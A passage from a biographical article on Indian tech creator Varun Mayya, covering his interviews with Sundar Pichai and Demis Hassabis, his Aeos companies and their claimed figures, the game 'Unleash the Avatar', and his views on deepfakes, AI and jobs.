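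They also discussed India's place in AI. Pichai called India one of Google's top markets and said that its developers were already using AI because the API, which lets their software use a model, was available there as everywhere else. This was a fairly safe answer, since access to a model lets Indian companies build products on it but does not help them build their own models.

Mayya also asked two sharper questions. According to Social Nation's *Sundar Pichai In Conversation With Varun Mayya On AI*, he asked about Google's handling of racial inaccuracies in AI images of historical figures, which had embarrassed the company earlier that year. He also asked about "wrapper" startups, which put their own interface on another company's AI model. He had some experience with these, since God In A Box was a wrapper around GPT-3.5. The press coverage focused on the film reference and did not report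 Pichai's answers to either question.

Mayya posted a clip on Instagram before the full interview went up on YouTube. The clip drew about 360,000 views and nearly 24,000 likes in ten hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *How Google CEO Sundar Pichai used iconic '3 Idiots' scene to explain*. Many commenters on the YouTube video congratulated him, and one praised him for asking such good questions in so little time. The interview is strong evidence that Google thought his audience worth reaching, but weaker evidence of his standing as a reporter, because technology companies often give creators access at their events for publicity.

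### Deepfakes and the use of other people's faces

The tools that make Mayya's avatar can also make deepfakes, synthetic videos that show real people doing or saying things they never did. He discussed both in late 2024 on the podcast The BarberShop with Shantanu, in an episode titled *How AI and Deepfakes are changing Content Creation for Modern Businesses*. The episode's description presents the technology mainly as a way to make content and build a personal brand.

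He has also warned that once the technology works in real time, scams are "only going to get more creative", according to Telecomlive's *Tech influencer warns about rapidly advancing AI tools*. A scammer using a real-time deepfake can look like a victim's relative or employer on a video call and answer the victim's questions, instead of only playing a prepared recording.

Mayya's rule is that you can copy yourself but not use other people's identities. He has admitted that his team had to cut back on AI likenesses. Achina Mayya had told Faisal that the Aevy TV team used deepfakes to recreate the Bollywood actor Ranbir Kapoor, and that the result "managed to fool a lot of people". She gave it as an example of the fun the team had, and Faisal's article does not mention whether Kapoor had agreed. If he had not, the video would break Varun's rule, though it may predate the rule.

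The rule also leaves open what a creator should tell viewers. Mayya's avatar doesn't use anyone else's identity, but viewers could still believe that he recorded the video himself. This matters little for a short news summary if the opinions come from his own voice note. It would matter more if the avatar recommended a product or described something Mayya was supposed to have seen for himself.

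## Aeos today and his views on AI and work

Aeos began in 2022 as a video business and is now a small group of companies. According to CreatorDB, Mayya's Instagram bio lists four ventures: Aeos Group, Aeos Labs, Aeos Games and Yaas Media.

Aeos still mainly makes videos, both for its own channels and for clients. It also scouts for talent, trains editors and creators, and builds AI tools for its own staff. These activities can support one another. A successful channel shows possible clients that the company can find an audience, much as Mayya's earlier videos helped to sell Scenes. It also attracts people who want to work in video, and training prepares some of them for jobs at the company. Client fees help pay their wages, and editors can tell the toolmakers which steps waste the most time.

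Mayya advertises the whole group on his Instagram account. All four long-term partnerships that CreatorDB records for the past year are with brands he founded or owns. The site estimates that a creator of his size could charge $15,000 to $36,000 for a sponsored post. This benchmark is not his actual price, but it gives an idea of what the free publicity is worth.

### The January 2026 figures

In January 2026 the company claimed to have 500 staff, who made 2,000 videos in a month and drew over a billion views. It also claimed profit margins three to four times those of a traditional video firm.

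Two thousand videos a month among 500 people is four each, or about one a week. That is surprisingly few given Mayya's claim that one of his news videos takes under ten minutes to make. At ten minutes each, 2,000 videos would take about 333 hours, so even if six people worked on every video for the full ten minutes, a dozen full-time staff could make them all. Most Aeos videos must therefore take much longer than his news posts, or most of the staff must do other work, such as sales, training and looking after clients, and probably both are true.

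The other average, 500,000 views per video, is rough because older videos also draw views. If 40% of the month's views went to videos from earlier months, the new ones averaged 300,000. A few hits could also account for much of the total, and a typical video would then have far fewer views than the average.

Varun and Achina Mayya's own channels account for about a tenth of the billion, based on the figure of 100 million on his publisher's page. The rest must come from other channels, presumably including those Aeos runs for clients. If some of those clients paid to promote their videos, part of the billion came from advertising.

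The claim about margins is the hardest to judge because the company gave no starting figure. If a traditional firm keeps Rs 10 of every Rs 100 it earns, Aeos would keep Rs 30 to 40. If the traditional firm keeps Rs 20, Aeos would keep Rs 60 to 80, which is hard to believe for a company that pays 500 salaries.

Assuming an average cost of Rs 50,000 per employee per month, Aeos would spend Rs 30 crore a year on wages, or Rs 12,500 per video. To make a 35% margin with no other costs, it would need sales of about Rs 46 crore a year. Indian private companies have to file yearly accounts with the government, and those accounts would show whether Aeos comes close to this figure. Press reports on the company do not cite any accounts, so the only evidence they offer for its profitability is the company's own claim.

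### Aeos Labs and Yaas Media

Aeos Labs does the engineering. Cutshort's *Aeos Labs*, a company profile on an Indian jobs site, describes a bootstrapped team of no more than 20 people, founded in 2023 and "focused on applied AI and automation". One of the company's job adverts offered Rs 7 to 9 lakh a year to an engineer in Bengaluru with up to two years' experience. It listed skills in building web applications and running them on rented servers. Labs therefore probably builds its tools around other companies' AI models, as Mayya did with God In A Box, instead of training its own.

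Yaas Media makes and runs channels. CreatorDB names Mayya as its founder and says he actively runs it, though AI helped write that part of the profile. A job advert from YAAS, a Bengaluru content studio that is almost certainly the same company, describes how the work is organised but does not mention him. The studio runs Instagram and YouTube channels for brands, including both existing accounts and new ones with no followers. It aims to make each account feel like a likeable creator's channel.

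Small teams called pods run one or two channels each. A pod usually has a "creative engineer" and a content lead, who sets the tone, develops the scripts and is responsible for the channel's growth. Other teams handle production, strategy and sound. This structure roughly fits the January figures. At four videos per person, a pod of four would publish 16 videos a month, about one every two days.

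Mayya's daily role at either company is unclear. According to CreatorDB, he founded both, but neither job page describes what he does there.

### *Unleash the Avatar*

Aeos Games is the furthest of the four from his usual work. Varun co-founded it with his brother Rohan Mayya, who is chief executive. Its first game, *Unleash the Avatar*, is a Soulslike, a type of action game named after *Dark Souls*. Players of these games die often and progress by learning how each enemy attacks.

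The hero, Vikram, tries to find out why demons and mutated creatures have overrun his home town, in a story loosely based on Indian mythology. According to the page for *Unleash the Avatar* on Steam, the online shop that will sell the game, he fights with a sword and a chakra, a throwing weapon. He can call the chakra back to him or teleport to it. He can also take on godlike powers for short periods.

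The studio has no publisher or outside investors, unlike Scenes, which had raised money from funds and individuals. In Outlook Respawn's *Aeos Games on Unleash the Avatar and India's Gaming Future* (2026), Rohan put the team at about 30 core members, with five to ten more helping part-time. Indian Television Dot Com's *Aeos Games reveals new Unleash the Avatar trailer, opens Steam wishlist push* (2026) gives 40, which matches if it includes the part-timers. Many of the team are new to making games, or at least games this large. If the core team earned only what Aeos Labs offered its junior engineer, their wages would total Rs 2.1 to 2.7 crore a year. The true cost must be higher, since the studio also employs experienced people and pays for motion capture and voice actors.

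Rohan said combat had been the hardest part and had taken most of the previous eight months. The team builds the environments with photogrammetry, which turns overlapping photographs of a real place into a three-dimensional model. The Chinese games site 3DM reported in *《对马岛之鬼》联合主创加盟开发《释放阿凡达》* (2026) that, according to Varun, the team had scanned the whole historic town of Chanderi in nine days.

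In June 2026 the studio released a new trailer through Game First Look, a showcase run by the Chinese video platform Bilibili. KrASIA's *BW2026 shows Bilibili expanding its gaming push across multiple fronts* (2026) describes Game First Look as a recurring programme to support independent games. Rohan chose the showcase over a Western event because Chinese players had been encouraging and gave detailed feedback. He also thought people who liked Indian films such as *RRR* and *Dangal* would enjoy a game with a similar tone.

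The trailer shows Vikram fighting a servant of Yama, the god of death. It was released alongside the news that Johnny Yong Bosch, an American voice actor known for *Persona 4* and *Bleach*, would voice Vikram. Casting Bosch was Varun's idea. Rohan was sceptical until they learned that Bosch had seen an earlier trailer and was interested. The studio also plans a version in an Indian language.

Players were much less kind when they tried a demo at Bilibili World, the platform's convention, in July. *Game thủ chê bai dữ dội game Soulslike AAA của Ấn Độ* (2026), from the Vietnamese games site GameK, reported that they liked the weight of the sword blows and little else. The only boss could hit them from far away and kill them in two blows. In the second half of the fight it flew up, summoned crows and dived with almost no warning, while smoke hid the arena and the camera kept losing its target.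 Players had to hold Ctrl and press a direction key to dodge, whereas most action games use the space bar or Shift. The demo also froze and went to a black screen.

GameK doesn't say how many players it drew on, and a convention demo is unfinished by nature. But the complaints are specific, and Varun had already admitted to one of the weaknesses about ten days earlier, when 3DM reported him saying that the visual effects still needed work because the studio had started on them only the year before. He was much more confident about the animation, which he credited to Sujay, a developer who had worked on *Ghost of Tsushima*, but players at the convention found it average or worse.

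The game now looks very unlikely to launch in 2026 as planned. In October 2025, Outlook Respawn's *Indian Studio Unveils Mythology-Driven Soulslike* (2025) gave 2026 as the target for a PC release, and Deccan Herald's *Bengaluru* (2026), a conference report, repeated it at the end of February. By April the Steam page listed the date only as "To be announced", and in July 3DM described the game as still at an early stage and some way from a release date. There appears to have been no release or new date since.

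### Why the game avoids generative AI

Rohan told Outlook Respawn that the game uses no generative AI (software that produces pictures, text or sound on request). The "enemy AI" in the studio's publicity refers to the rules that decide when an opponent attacks or holds back. When the first long gameplay video came out, Gematsu's *Indian Epics-inspired Soulslike action RPG Unleash the Avatar ‘Early Alpha Gameplay’ trailer* (2025) quoted him calling every part of the game "lovingly hand-crafted".

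The two products earn money differently, which may explain why a group that makes videos with synthetic voices and faces sells a game on the absence of such things. In a news video, speed matters more than polish. A player pays for a game once, spends many hours looking closely at it, and has many others to choose from. Aeos Games cited a count of more than 21,000 new games on Steam in 2025. Scans of real Indian towns help its game stand out in a way that generated scenery probably wouldn't.

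Using AI art also carries a risk. In May 2026 players criticized the Chinese role-playing game *Neverness to Everness* over claims that it contained undisclosed AI-made art. GamingonPhone's *Hotta Studio faces backlash over undisclosed AI assets in Neverness to Everness* (2026) reported that the popular streamer Ironmouse dropped a sponsored broadcast, allegedly because the company had told her team there was no AI art in the game. The developer replied that human artists had made most of it. Other players defended the game, but a small studio with no publisher would struggle to withstand even a divided reaction.

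On 17 February 2026, Mayya moderated a public talk in Bengaluru between Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Govindan Rangarajan, director of the Indian Institute of Science. The institute's transcript, *Fireside Chat*, records his reaction to Genie, a DeepMind model that turns a written description into a world the user can move around in. He first thought that he needed to use it, then wondered how long he had left to release his own game.

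Hassabis only partly reassured him. He said that Genie's worlds stayed coherent for just a minute and that a good game would still need a designer. But he expected that within a year or two AI would be very good at turning concept drawings into finished 3D objects. A long delay would therefore hurt *Unleash the Avatar* beyond the missed sales season, because rivals could soon produce detailed scenery much more cheaply.

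### Creators and their audiences

Mayya believes audiences are loyal to a person and do not much mind if AI helped make the video. He accepts that AI removes some of the labour, but argues that good writers remain scarce.

The *Neverness to Everness* dispute counts against the first claim if it means that audiences don't care about AI at all, but it partly supports a narrower version. Ironmouse is a VTuber, a streamer who appears on screen as an animated character. Her fans accept an artificial face because they know a real person is performing live behind it. The players in May were angry about AI that they believed a company had hidden from them. On that reading, viewers will accept Mayya's avatar as long as they know about it and trust that the opinions are his.

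His followers' high response rate is consistent with this but can't prove it, because CreatorDB does not separate his avatar videos from the ones he films himself.

Viewers' loyalty to a person is awkward for the client business, though. YAAS has to make a brand's channel feel like a creator's, although the brand has no face or opinions of its own. If viewers come for the presenter, they may leave when the presenter does. The same loyalty makes Aeos depend heavily on Mayya, whose account is one of its main advertisements.

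The claim about writers is more convincing. Now that any creator can afford an avatar, creators are left to compete on their choice of subject and their scripts. The YAAS advert supports this, since it makes one person responsible for scripts, formats and tone on each channel. Language models can also write scripts, so having something worth saying may be a scarcer skill than putting it into sentences.

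### Jobs and India's software exports

Mayya has discussed AI and employment for years. The Inspiring Talk, a podcast that interviewed him while he was at Avalon Labs, advertised an episode on how AI was taking over jobs and how listeners could protect theirs. The host called him "bullish about AI". The Neon Show's *Varun Mayya On India Vs America, AI Creators, Job Loss* (2024) also covered job losses.

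Mayya sounded more anxious in February 2026, when he told Hassabis that he was personally worried about India's exports of IT services, which he put at more than $200 billion a year. He had read a post that restated that sum as a number of tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure and sell their models' output. The comparison implies that a foreign client who now pays an Indian firm to write software could buy much of the same work from a model.

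He said India has some great engineers, but some go abroad. Many who stay are "good, but not great", and they now compete with models that keep improving. He added that programming no longer feels like a craft to many Indian engineers, because they are just writing instructions in English.

Hassabis advised engineers to become very good with the new tools, which might let one person do ten times as much. He compared the change to programmers' earlier moves from assembly language, which spells out each step for the processor, to C and then to Python. Each move had let more people build things. He also said the tools make opportunities more equal because people everywhere can use much the same ones.

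This is good advice for an individual, but it doesn't remove Mayya's worry about the country. If each engineer produces ten times as much, clients must want ten times as much software for everyone to keep their jobs. A level playing field may also hurt India in particular, because its IT firms have long sold skilled work done at lower wages than their clients would pay at home, and that advantage shrinks when the work needs fewer people.

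Aeos offers mixed evidence on the question. It has hired hundreds of people while using AI heavily, and Labs advertised for the kind of junior engineer Mayya worries about. But its claimed margins imply that it spends less per video. If a traditional firm keeps Rs 10 of every Rs 100 and Aeos keeps Rs 35 at the same prices, Aeos spends about 28% less to make each video, and wages are normally the largest cost in such work. A company can also grow by taking business from slower rivals, so Aeos's hiring is weak evidence about the total number of jobs in video.

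Mayya also sees a problem in how India trains its engineers. He asked Rangarajan whether the country was wrong to teach the sciences as separate subjects, and said he had met mechanical engineers who had no interest in any other branch of engineering. Rangarajan agreed and blamed the shift from universities to specialised research institutes, including his own. He expected AI to make the problem worse because it requires people who can combine fields. Mayya had made a related complaint about exam-minded students to Sundar Pichai in 2024.

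### Artificial general intelligence and AI risk

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do the full range of mental work people can. Mayya told the audience in Bengaluru that he grew up reading Isaac Asimov's science fiction and always expected AGI to arrive one day. When Gemini and similar models appeared, he felt it had, but then he kept finding something else a system had to do before it counted. As a private joke about this, he called himself "waiting for AGI" on Twitter.

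As his joke suggests, someone who changes the test each time a model passes it can never find out whether AGI has arrived. Mayya offered no fixed test of his own and asked Hassabis which ability would convince him. Hassabis said he had always defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. One test, he said, would be to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. In February, he thought AGI was still a few years away.

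Mayya has said much less about whether AGI would be dangerous. His warnings concern more immediate problems, mainly deepfake scams and the loss of work, and he didn't ask Hassabis that day about keeping control of very capable systems. He came closest at the end, after Hassabis had been looking forward to robots and automated laboratories. Mayya said it reminded him of the film *Transcendence*, in which an AI gets "a couple of hands" and then keeps improving itself. He called the prospect "very cool" and moved on to questions from the audience.
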